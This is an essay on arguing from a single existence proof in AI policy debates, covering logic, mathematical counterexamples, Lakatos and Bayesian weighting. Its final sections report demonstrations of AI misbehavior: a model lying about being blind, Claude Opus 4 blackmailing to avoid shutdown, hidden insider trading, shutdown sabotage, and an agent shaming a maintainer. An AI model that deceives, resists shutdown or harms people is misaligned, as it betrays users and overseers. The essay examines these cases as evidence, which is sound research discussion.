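# Arguing from a Single Existence Proof in AI Safety and Policy Debates

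## What an existence proof is and how it refutes a claim of necessity

An existence proof, in debates about AI, is a single actual case offered to show that something is possible. It is usually a reply to the claim that one thing cannot be built without another. In December 2023, OpenAI told the British Parliament that it was "impossible" to train the leading AI models of the day without copyrighted material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it's "impossible" to train state-of-the-art models without copyrighted data*. In 2025, researchers from 14 institutions trained a language model on only public-domain and openly licensed text. Engadget reported this under the title *It turns out you can train AI models without copyrighted material*.

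OpenAI's statement is a necessity claim, a claim that a result is impossible without a certain resource, condition or practice. The reply offers a counterexample, a case that has the result without the thing said to be necessary. People argue the same way about how many chips a strong model takes, whether developers should release their models openly, and whether a company can be both careful and competitive. Whether the reply is decisive or beside the point depends mostly on exactly what the first speaker claimed.

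### The logical form

A necessity claim is about every case. "Nobody builds X without Y" means that every success has Y. Write S(x) for "x is a success" and Y(x) for "x has the condition", and the claim is

∀x (S(x) → Y(x)): for every x, if x is a success, then x has Y.

On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out, "if p, then q" is false in just one situation: p holds and q does not. So the denial of the necessity claim is

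∃x (S(x) ∧ ¬Y(x)): there is an x that is a success and lacks Y.

One such x is enough. It makes no difference how many other successes had Y.

No single example can prove a claim of necessity the way a single counterexample can refute it. Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no number of observations can verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. In number theory, for example, George Pólya asked in 1919 whether, for every whole number above 1, at least half of the numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This is true for every number from 2 to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

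AI has far fewer confirming cases, and they are not independent, because developers copy what worked for earlier developers. If every strong model so far had Y, the reason may be that nothing else works, or that Y was easy to include and nobody had a reason to try doing without it.

No number of failures alone can refute the claim that success without Y is possible, though a single success would prove it. A team that tries to do without Y and fails has not shown that Y is necessary, since the team may have gone about it badly.

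### Exhibiting an object and proving that one must exist

The term comes from mathematics, where the simplest way to prove that something exists is to give an example. To prove that there are whole numbers x and y with x³ − y² = 13, Demirbaş and Rechnitzer, in *Existence Proofs*, give x = 17 and y = 70, since 4,913 − 4,900 = 13. They tell their students that the proof need not include how the pair was found.

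A produced object can also bring down a necessity claim. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to an nth power, so at least five fifth powers to make a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, ran a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer and published, in a paper a few lines long, a case with four:

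27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check it. Mathematicians call a proof of this sort constructive.

A non-constructive proof shows that an object must exist without producing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives the usual example, a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Take √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again, and the result is √2 squared, or 2, which is the example. The proof doesn't show which of the two cases holds. A constructive proof is also available, since √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3. When David Hilbert used non-constructive methods in 1890 to prove a famous theorem in algebra, Paul Gordan objected that this was theology and not mathematics. Hermann Weyl later remarked that pure existence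 proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

A proof can show that something exists without finding it. According to course notes from East Carolina University, the best methods for telling whether a large number has factors give a yes or no without finding any. A counterexample can also be proved to exist this way. In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture, a claim about all whole numbers above 1, without identifying a number for which it fails. As late as 2024, researchers were still narrowing down where the first failure might lie.

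Mathematicians sometimes reserve the phrase "existence proof" for non-constructive proofs, which show that something must exist without producing an example. In AI debates, the speaker instead points to a particular model or company to show that a cheap or safe model is possible, so the argument depends on the facts about that example.

A constructive proof may refute a claim without explaining why its example works. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the Jacobian conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map in any number of complex variables has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a post on X, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture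 is false thanx’* quotes in its title. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, which gave no explanation of why the map works. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which terms appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them. The counterexample still refutes the conjecture, but because the map has three variables, it does not settle the question for maps in two.

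### What a genuine counterexample needs

Checking a counterexample is harder outside mathematics. Popper thought refutation was simple in logic but difficult in practice, because a measurement error or a biased observer can make a result seem to conflict with a theory when it doesn't. He compared accepting a counterexample to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by an agreed procedure and a court may later overturn.

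An existence proof refutes a claim of necessity only if the case achieved the result, the supposedly necessary condition was absent, and the claim was meant to cover cases like this one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a locked front door to explain necessary conditions. Suppose the owner says that nobody can open the door without violence unless they use the key, and a neighbor answers that the owner's son got in last night without a key. The neighbor may have seen the son on the porch and wrongly assumed he got in, or the son may have used a spare key the neighbor didn't know about. If the son broke the frame with his shoulder, he did get in without a key, but the owner's claim still stands because it was about opening the door without violence. If he slid a plastic card past the latch and did no damage, the owner's claim is false.

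The porch example fails the success criterion, the standard for counting a case as having achieved the result. The flowerpot key is a hidden input, something a successful case depended on but the argument leaves out. Hidden inputs are probably the hardest of these failures to catch in AI, since outsiders seldom see everything that went into a model.

In the copyright dispute, what the existence proof refutes depends on the claim's wording. OpenAI had spoken of "leading" models, but the 2025 model performed about as well as a similarly sized model that Meta released in 2023, Engadget reported. It therefore refutes the broad claim that no useful language model can be trained without copyrighted material, but not the claim about leading ones. However, openly licensed text is normally still under copyright; the owner has just given permission in advance. The researchers did without unlicensed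 text, which is probably what most people in the dispute care about but not quite what OpenAI's sentence was about.

### Arguments that resemble an existence proof

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has complained about arguments from one case. His main example is the argument that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine. As an existence proof, this shows that a worry about a new thing can be mistaken, which nobody had denied. To reach a conclusion about AI, the speaker needs one of two further arguments. To argue by analogy, the speaker would have to show that AI resembles coffee in whatever determines whether a thing is dangerous. To generalize, the speaker would have to show that most such worries turn out to be mistaken, and a single case cannot establish how often that happens.

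Alexander then finds the same pattern in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the risks of AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Rutherford's mistake refutes the claim that eminent physicists are never wrong about what is impossible, but it supports the possibility of superintelligent AI only by analogy. Alexander thinks it justifies at most slightly more humility.

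An existence proof differs from an analogy in that its case falls within the scope of the claim. Lander and Parkin's equation is one of those that Euler's conjecture rules out, so it refutes the conjecture without any argument from similarity.

An existence proof also differs from an explanation of how something might be possible, as Szilard's story illustrates. In 1933 he had a mechanism: a neutron strikes an atom, the atom gives off more than one neutron, and those strike further atoms. But he did not know of an element that would behave this way, and nobody achieved a self-sustaining reaction until December 1942. An explanation like his can remove a reason for thinking something impossible, but an obstacle that nobody has thought of may still stand in the way. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin refute "all birds can fly" by noting that emus are birds, that emus cannot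 fly, and that people have observed many of them. The last step is necessary because an imagined emu would refute nothing. Similarly, a research plan for a cheap and safe model explains how one might be possible, but only the model itself would be an existence proof.

### From "possible" to "easy"

The most common mistake people make with a sound existence proof is to claim more than it shows. They go from "it can be done" to "it is easy", "it is what normally happens", or "anyone could do it".

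The openly licensed model shows that building such a model is possible, but not that it is easy. Machines could not read much of the data, so humans had to go through it, and the team had to work out which license applied to each website. Engadget quotes Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, as saying, "And that's just really hard." Some people make the opposite mistake of hearing how hard the work was and carrying on as though it had not refuted the claim of impossibility.

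One success shows that something can be done, but not that anyone could do it, a further step that is tempting when the success is an underdog's. In June 2023 an Indian investor asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and added that it was their job to try anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) describes how people shared the clip to mock him in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model and put its training cost at $5.6 million. Critics dispute that figure, but if it is right, one company trained one strong model for that sum, which undermines "totally hopeless". Three engineers with $10 million still might not be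 able to do the same, because being able to train a model costs more than the training itself. Storyboard18 reported Altman's reply that February that staying at the frontier is expensive, which a single release does not refute.

Alexander uses the lottery as a comparison. Somebody won it, so winning is possible, but that gives a ticket holder who is confident of losing no reason to reconsider.

### The AI terms

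Whether a case in AI meets the three requirements often depends on what a few technical terms mean. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 2025 model had seven billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

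Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on selected examples or on ratings of the model's answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A team that fine-tunes somebody else's pretrained model may spend very little, but it benefits from pretraining that another developer paid for. An argument that doesn't mention this pretraining relies on an unstated input.

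Compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run a model. A common rule of thumb for training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. This figure excludes the experiments and failed attempts that came before the training run.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model that matched the frontier in 2023 could be far behind it in 2025. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Outsiders can run and alter such a model even if its developer keeps the training data and code private.

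## How strong the claim is, and how it is narrowed after a counterexample

Suppose a government wants to ban companies from using customers' phone calls to train speech-recognition programs. A company objects that nobody can build an accurate program without such calls. A university team then builds one from sentences that 4,000 volunteers read aloud, and it gets 6 words in every 100 wrong. The best commercial program, which was trained on calls, gets 3 wrong. When the team started work three years earlier, the best commercial program got 6 wrong.

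Whether the team has refuted the company's claim depends on which of at least six claims the company meant. They run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Version | The company's claim | What the university's program does to it |
|---|---|---|
| No one can ever | Nobody will ever build an accurate program without customers' calls | Refutes it, if 6 errors in 100 counts as accurate |
| No one can today | Nobody can build one with present methods | Refutes it, if the team used methods that existed when the company spoke |
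| No one can at frontier quality | Nobody can match the best program without calls | Nothing, since it makes twice as many errors |
| No one can at acceptable cost | Nobody can do it for less than $1 million | Refutes it only if the volunteers' time counts as free |
| Most cannot | Most developers could not do it | Very little, since it is one success |
| The industry cannot | Developers as a group could not supply the country without calls | Very little, unless other developers can use what the team made |

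The top row claims strict necessity, meaning that no case can succeed without the condition. The next two rows limit that claim to a date or a level of quality. The last three claim practical necessity, meaning that success without the condition is too costly, rare or slow to rely on. A single case can refute any of the first four versions if its methods are old enough, its results good enough or its costs low enough for the version in question. It cannot refute either of the last two unless the industry is so small that one developer makes up most of it.

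A later case can still refute a claim that something can't be done "today". If the makers of a program that appears in 2030 used only methods, machines and recordings that people already had in 2026, then it was possible to build it in 2026, even though nobody had. The program's appearance in 2030 does not show this by itself.

"Acceptable cost" is vague until somebody gives a figure and says whose costs count. Suppose the team spent $300,000 and each volunteer read aloud for ten hours. If that time is worth $20 an hour, the volunteers contributed another $800,000 worth of work, which puts the total over the company's limit. People also dispute how much real projects spent, as with DeepSeek.

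If nineteen out of twenty developers use customers' calls, that is only weak evidence that most developers need those calls, since they may never have tried to work without them.

The claim about the industry can be true when the claim about most developers is false, and the reverse can also happen. Volunteers who will help one university may not help twenty companies, so each company might be able to do what the team did, but they might not all be able to do it at once. If the team publishes its recordings, the whole industry can use them, including companies that could never have collected them. It is then true that most developers could not have done this themselves, but false that the industry cannot manage without calls.

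Speakers seldom say which version of the claim they mean. After a counterexample, they often say they meant a version further down the table, and sometimes that is true.

### Lakatos and the picture frame

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied what mathematicians do when a counterexample turns up. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, told the history of one formula as a classroom dialogue, in which the pupils take up positions that mathematicians, mostly of the nineteenth century, had held. The formula is Euler's. Count the vertices (corners), edges and faces of a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and

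V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time, in an order that also leaves the total unchanged, until only one remains. For that triangle, 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Counting the face cut out at the start brings the total to 2.

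A square wooden picture frame with mitred corners has four outer and four inner corners at the front and the same at the back, which makes 16 vertices. It has four faces on the front, four on the back, four around the outside and four around the hole, which makes 16 faces. The front has 12 edges, the back has 12, and 8 more run from front to back, which makes 32. The formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, notes that this example appeared in print in 1813 but was overlooked in works of 1827 and 1858.

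One of Lakatos's pupils, Gamma, says that "a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten." Another, Delta, keeps the formula and changes the meaning of "polyhedron", which Lakatos calls monster-barring. When someone produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F is 4, Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so this is two polyhedra. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 3, so Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, Delta adds a clause about how planes that pass through the hole cut the figure. Lakatos took that clause from an 1890 paper by Ernest de Jonquières, and points out that it also excludes some polyhedra that have no hole. Alpha, who keeps finding the counterexamples, suggests simply defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. A mathematician had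 proposed something similar in 1860.

Beta admits that the frame is a polyhedron and that it breaks the formula, and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) contrasts it with monster-barring, which denies that the case is a counterexample. But Beta's list of exceptions has to grow when the teacher brings up the joined tetrahedra, and nobody can say when it is complete. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes, but this excludes some polyhedra that satisfy the formula. A cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face isn't convex, yet it has 9 vertices, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

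The teacher goes back to the proof to find the step that fails. If you cut one face out of a rubber picture frame, the rest will not lie flat. The proof depends on the rest lying flat, so the teacher makes that a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra fail the same condition, though Delta and Beta had needed a separate clause for each. The dented cube meets the condition, so the theorem covers it again.

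Alpha finds a counterexample to the improved theorem too, a cube with a smaller cube sitting on top. Lakatos counts 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This shape can be stretched flat, but the face around the base of the small cube is a ring. One diagonal across a ring does not cut it in two, so the second step of the proof fails. The teacher then adds the assumption that a diagonal cuts any face in two.

This method still allows cheating. Gamma produces a cylinder, which has three faces, two edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 1. Alpha had made fun of Delta for adding clauses, but he now replies that everybody had always taken "stretched" to mean "stretched in one piece".

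### Telling refinement from evasion

Outside mathematics, Delta's move is called "no true Scotsman". The name comes from a story in Flew's *Thinking about Thinking* (1975). A Scottish chauvinist reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and says that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about something worse in Aberdeen, and says that no true Scotsman would do such a thing. Flew thinks the man should have withdrawn his original claim, perhaps replacing it with a weaker one about most or some Scots.

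Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* explains that redefining a term to avoid withdrawing a claim makes the claim uninformative. "All swans are white" is false but informative. If someone who has just heard about black swans says "All true swans are white", the claim is true only because the speaker has decided not to call black ones true swans, and it gives no information about birds. The speech company would be doing the same if it replied that a program with 6 errors in 100 is not real speech recognition, even though it was selling one like that three years ago.

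Appealing to what a word really means is sometimes a legitimate way to answer a counterexample. Love of All Wisdom (2014), a philosophy blog, compares the No True Scotsman reply with that of someone who says that all fish breathe through gills and, on hearing about whales, answers that whales aren't truly fish. The two replies have the same form, and the one about whales is correct. The blog's test is whether the speaker already had the narrower definition in mind or keeps changing it to escape counterexamples. *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a True Fallacy?* (2017) likewise argues that the move may be legitimate in some contexts, such as discussions of classification.

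Nobody else can check what a speaker had in mind. A test based on it also seems too strict, because people often discover what they meant only when an odd case comes up. Lakatos's teacher never denies having overlooked the picture frame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought that crude versions of Popper's view make too much of the history of science look irrational, since scientists often keep theories that, under those versions, they should have abandoned as refuted. So narrowing a claim after a counterexample can't be a fault in itself. Three things about the narrowed claim are easier to check than the speaker's earlier thoughts.

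The narrowed claim should be on record before the next case arrives. The company might ask, as Lakatos's teacher does, why anyone thought customers' calls were necessary. Presumably, people on the phone mumble, interrupt each other and call from noisy streets, while volunteers reading sentences do not. If that was the reason, the company should claim that a program trained without real calls will do badly on speech like that. The trial is a fair test if the company publishes this claim before anyone tries the university's program on such speech, but the claim counts for much less if the company waits for the results.

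Whoever makes the claim should also say what would refute it. "Will do badly" is too vague to test, but "will get more than 15 words in 100 wrong on calls to the emergency services" can be tested. Lakatos later used a similar test for changes to scientific theories. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* gives the example of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. This reconciles creation with the fossils but can't be tested independently. A milder case is the claim in the Alcoholics Anonymous handbook that no real alcoholic ever regains control over drinking. As Fallacy Files points out, under that rule anyone who does regain control was never a real alcoholic, so you can't be sure that someone is one until they die.

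Finally, the narrowed claim should still support the policy it was offered for. The company was arguing against a ban on using any customer's calls. If it can now defend only a claim about emergency calls, it has a case for exempting the emergency services from the ban but no longer has one against the ban itself. People often miss this because they return to the broad claim once the critic has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owners farmed the pleasant land of the bailey and withdrew to a cramped tower, the motte, when attacked. On the blog Practical Ethics, he describes how the attackers eventually give up and the defenders return to the bailey. A company follows this pattern if it tells engineers that its claim covers only emergency calls but tells ministers that it covers all calls. Falling back on the narrow claim is fine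 if the policy never needed a broader one.

The same tests apply to the people who offered the counterexample. Suppose they claim that any competent developer can do without customers' calls. If a developer tries and fails, and they reply that the developer can't have been competent, they commit the no-true-Scotsman fallacy too. To avoid this, they have to define competence beforehand, by something other than success at this task.

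### When the standard moves

OpenAI's statement about copyrighted material concerned the leading models of its day. A phrase like that can refer to the level of quality the leading models had reached when OpenAI made the statement, or to whichever models are in the lead when a challenger finishes its own.

If the level is fixed, the claim usually gets easier to test as time passes. The university team has already refuted the claim that nobody can match the best speech program of three years ago without using customers' calls. If the level moves with the leader, the team has refuted nothing, because the leader halved its errors while the team was working. Suppose the team starts again, aims for 3 errors in 100 and gets there in another three years. If the leader keeps up its pace, it will be down to 1.5. The team could go on like this indefinitely, reaching its target every time and still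 making twice as many errors as the leader.

One argument that the moving claim is empty comes from the philosophy of religion. *Antony Flew on Religious Language* attributes to Flew the view that believers who let nothing count as evidence against their belief are not claiming anything. A company that answers every new program with "but that isn't today's best" may look much like these believers.

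I find a different argument more persuasive.

A better argument is that the team has a fraction of the company's staff and money, so it would probably have finished late even with all the calls it wanted. If so, its repeated losses are not evidence that the calls are necessary. Only the leading developers could run a proper test, and they already have the calls and little reason to stop using them.

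Still, a claim can be very hard to refute without being empty. An example is the claim that nobody can hold the marathon world record without training at altitude. The record keeps falling, and almost nobody who trains at sea level will ever get near it, but a single runner could refute the claim in one race. Similarly, a leading company could refute the claim about speech programs by training its next one without customers' calls and staying in the lead. Being in the lead may also be what matters to users, since an ambulance service choosing a program this year wants the best one available.

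In the *Letters to the Editor* page of the magazine Philosophy Now, Flew denied that his well-known note on the subject had called theological claims meaningless. He had wanted believers to explain what they meant by telling him what would count as a disproof. It seems right to ask the speech company the same thing, and it could answer that a program from any leading developer, without calls and within half an error of the best, would count.

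Without waiting for a small team to catch up, someone could also train two programs of the same size on the same budget, one with customers' calls and one without, and compare them. If they did equally well, the company would lose its main reason for thinking that the calls keep the leader ahead, though a larger pair might still give a different result.

So the moving claim has content, but it matters to the ban only to the extent that the government cares about having the best program at any given moment. If most people would be content with a program three years behind the best, the ban makes them wait three years for it, and the government has to decide whether the privacy of their calls is worth the wait.

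## How much a single success should change a belief

The university's speech program is very weak evidence against the claim that most developers could not manage without customers' calls. How weak depends on how people heard of it. A journalist might have picked one university project at random and found that it worked, or twenty universities might have tried and the journalist wrote about the one that succeeded. The program would make the same 6 errors in 100 words in both cases, but it would be stronger evidence against the claim in the first.

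The number of attempts doesn't matter for the strict claim that nobody can build an accurate program without calls. If that claim is true, every attempt will fail, so a single genuine success refutes it, however hard people searched for one. Lander and Parkin found their counterexample to Euler's conjecture through a computer search, and it still disproves the conjecture.

The success must be genuine, though, and outside mathematics a long search is more likely to produce a false one. Suppose success is impossible, but each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling whoever checks it, perhaps because some of the test sentences got into the training recordings. Twenty attempts then have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success. Testing the winning program again on new recordings can catch such mistakes. If the program passes, the nineteen failures no longer matter to the strict claim.

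### Two hypotheses about the success rate

They still matter a great deal to the claim about most developers, which is about how often attempts succeed. Suppose one hypothesis is that 5% of attempts without customers' calls succeed, and another is that 50% do. We can weigh a piece of evidence between them by dividing its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, which gives a likelihood ratio.

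If the journalist picked one attempt at random and it succeeded, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.05, so the evidence favors the 50% hypothesis by 10 to 1. If all anyone knows is that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded, the probabilities are

1 − 0.50²⁰ ≈ 1 on the 50% hypothesis, and

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 on the 5% hypothesis.

The ratio is then only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should end up 91% confident in the higher rate after the random pick, but only 61% confident after the search. The longer the search, the less its success reveals:

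| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if 5% succeed | Chance if 50% succeed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Suppose the journalist also reports that the other nineteen attempts failed. The chance of exactly one success in twenty is about 0.38 if each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and about 0.00002 if each has a 50% chance. The evidence now favors the lower rate by roughly 20,000 to 1, although the program that worked is the same.

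The true rate could of course be something other than 5% or 50%. A common way to allow for this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If someone starts with a uniform prior over the success rate, one success in one attempt raises their estimate of that rate from 0.5 to 2/3, while one success in twenty lowers it to 2/22, or about 0.09. If they know only that at least one of the twenty attempts succeeded, their estimate is about 0.52, hardly more than the 0.5 they started with.

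The figure of 2/3 depends heavily on the prior, which is optimistic for a difficult project. If someone starts out thinking low rates are much more likely, say with a density of 19(1 − p)¹⁸ over the success rate p, their first estimate is 5%. One success in one attempt raises it only to about 9.5%.

People usually don't know how many attempts there were, because teams that fail rarely announce it. It helps to ask instead whether you would have heard about this attempt if it had failed. If the university said in advance what it was trying and promised to publish the result either way, you can treat its success much like the result of an attempt picked at random.

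### Coffee, tanks and chain reactions

Someone who wants to show that worries about AI are overblown can look through centuries of worries until they find one that came to nothing. Scott Alexander's essay on the coffee argument, which he calls the "coffeepocalypse", is largely about this problem. Alexander also considers several ways such an example might still count for something.

He thinks a single success, as an existence proof, can refute only someone who claims complete certainty. Few people who warn about AI say they are certain of disaster, and he finds it uncharitable to suspect them of that certainty.

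Perhaps the speaker mentions coffee to remind people of many other false alarms, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But listeners could just as easily remember tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown, or perhaps ever could show, which mistake is more common, though he admits that requiring such proof would rule out most public argument.

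His most useful comparison is with the war in Ukraine. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win because it has good tanks, but a hundred other factors matter about as much. Each side is bound to be ahead in some of them, so a person looking for a point in Russia's favor was certain to find one. If that is how the person came up with the tanks, they should change nobody's mind. If the person just happened to learn about the tanks, they should count a little. For example, suppose Russia is ahead in either 70 of the hundred factors or 30. Learning that it is ahead in a randomly chosen factor favors the first possibility by 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1.

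Coffee may not be a good example of a false alarm. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that people did organize in them before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

He then asks whether Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard is any better, and admits he liked it when he first heard it. The story is no better as evidence of how often experts are wrong. It is memorable because less than a day passed between the dismissal and the discovery, which is a sign of how carefully somebody chose it. Physicists have also been right to dismiss perpetual motion machines for a very long time.

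But a story like this can do more than Alexander allows when the opponent really did claim that something was impossible. OpenAI called training without copyrighted material "impossible", and Altman told his questioner in India that competing was "totally hopeless". It isn't uncharitable to answer such claims with a single case, because one counterexample is enough to refute them.

Russell's story is also more useful if it includes how Rutherford went wrong. Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms, which on average took more energy than it gave back. Szilard's idea relied on neutrons, which have no electric charge. Rutherford's reasons were good for the method he had in mind but did not apply to Szilard's. So when somebody calls a certain kind of AI impossible, it makes sense to ask whether their reasons cover every method or only the present ones, however rare mistakes like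 Rutherford's are.

### Lists of technologies that turned out safe

Some people cite many false alarms instead of one. In a 2023 public debate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mentioned old fears about writing, the printing press and trains, including the fear that train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. He also referred to a website that collects newspaper warnings that later proved wrong.

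A list of only mistaken warnings has the same fault as the single example. Every item on it would be a mistaken warning whether 5% or 95% of all warnings were mistaken, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities stays at 1 to 1 however long the list gets.

The fault is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. A treatment may look effective, for example, because only patients strong enough to live until it began received it. Here the filter selects technologies that turned out safe, which excludes airships for mass transport, leaded gasoline and some pesticides. An opponent could list only those to "prove" that AI will be a disaster. Even a complete and fair history would not settle the question, since it could not include a technology that had killed everybody.

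Some of these lists have a better argument behind them, which is that people make a technology safe by learning from its early failures. Early engines often caught fire, so engineers added firewalls and extinguishers, and now engines rarely burn. One good example like this may be stronger evidence than a hundred newspaper clippings, because it explains how a dangerous technology becomes safe. The disagreement is then about whether people would notice the early failures of AI systems and survive them long enough to fix the systems, and a tally of past technologies is little evidence on that question.

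### Single demonstrations of AI misbehavior

People who worry about AI can also pick cases that suit their argument. Much of the recent argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) complained that much of the best-known evidence for scheming is anecdotal. They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

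A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". From an enormous amount of signing, her trainers wrote down what impressed them most, without working out how often an apt combination would come up by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of sixteen signs requesting an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

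Summerfield and colleagues see similar trouble in a story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and lied to the worker about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had in coming up with the lie.

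A second famous case came out of an open search. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to fictional emails revealing that an employee planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model proposed emailing the chief executive instead, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept closing off options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch added that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Still, if researchers keep rewriting a scenario until something goes wrong, they are nearly as likely to succeed eventually with a model that almost never blackmails anyone as with one that often would. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that such methods were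 in effect designed to grab headlines.

One demonstration is enough to refute the claim that models never behave in a certain way. In an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Summerfield and colleagues report that the three researchers called their result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely the behavior was in practice.

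The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone had said "never". Few researchers would say that about models in general, but a developer makes a claim about every case when it promises that its model will always stop when told to, or that a filter blocks every request for help with a weapon. Testers should then search for failures as hard as they can, and they can fairly report a single one because it disproves the claim.

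One demonstration can also establish that a model is able to do something, provided the behavior is too elaborate to be luck. A cyberattack that takes many steps is very unlikely to work by accident, though two signs can easily occur together by chance. But a single demonstration doesn't show how inclined the model is to do it. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and you have to watch more points to find out.

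Sometimes it isn't clear what a demonstration is an example of. In one experiment, researchers gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through to allow themselves to be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a follow-up investigation that traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The experiment refutes the claim that models always let people shut them down when told to, but it is much weaker evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves, which is how many people read it.

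### Counting the other runs

Since then, some researchers have answered the complaint about anecdotes by looking for cases outside the laboratory, and others by counting the runs in which nothing happened.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, examined posts on the social network X in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of their conversations with AI systems. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that looked like scheming or related behavior. They offer the individual incidents as proof that behavior previously seen only in experiments also happens in the real world. In the most serious one, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

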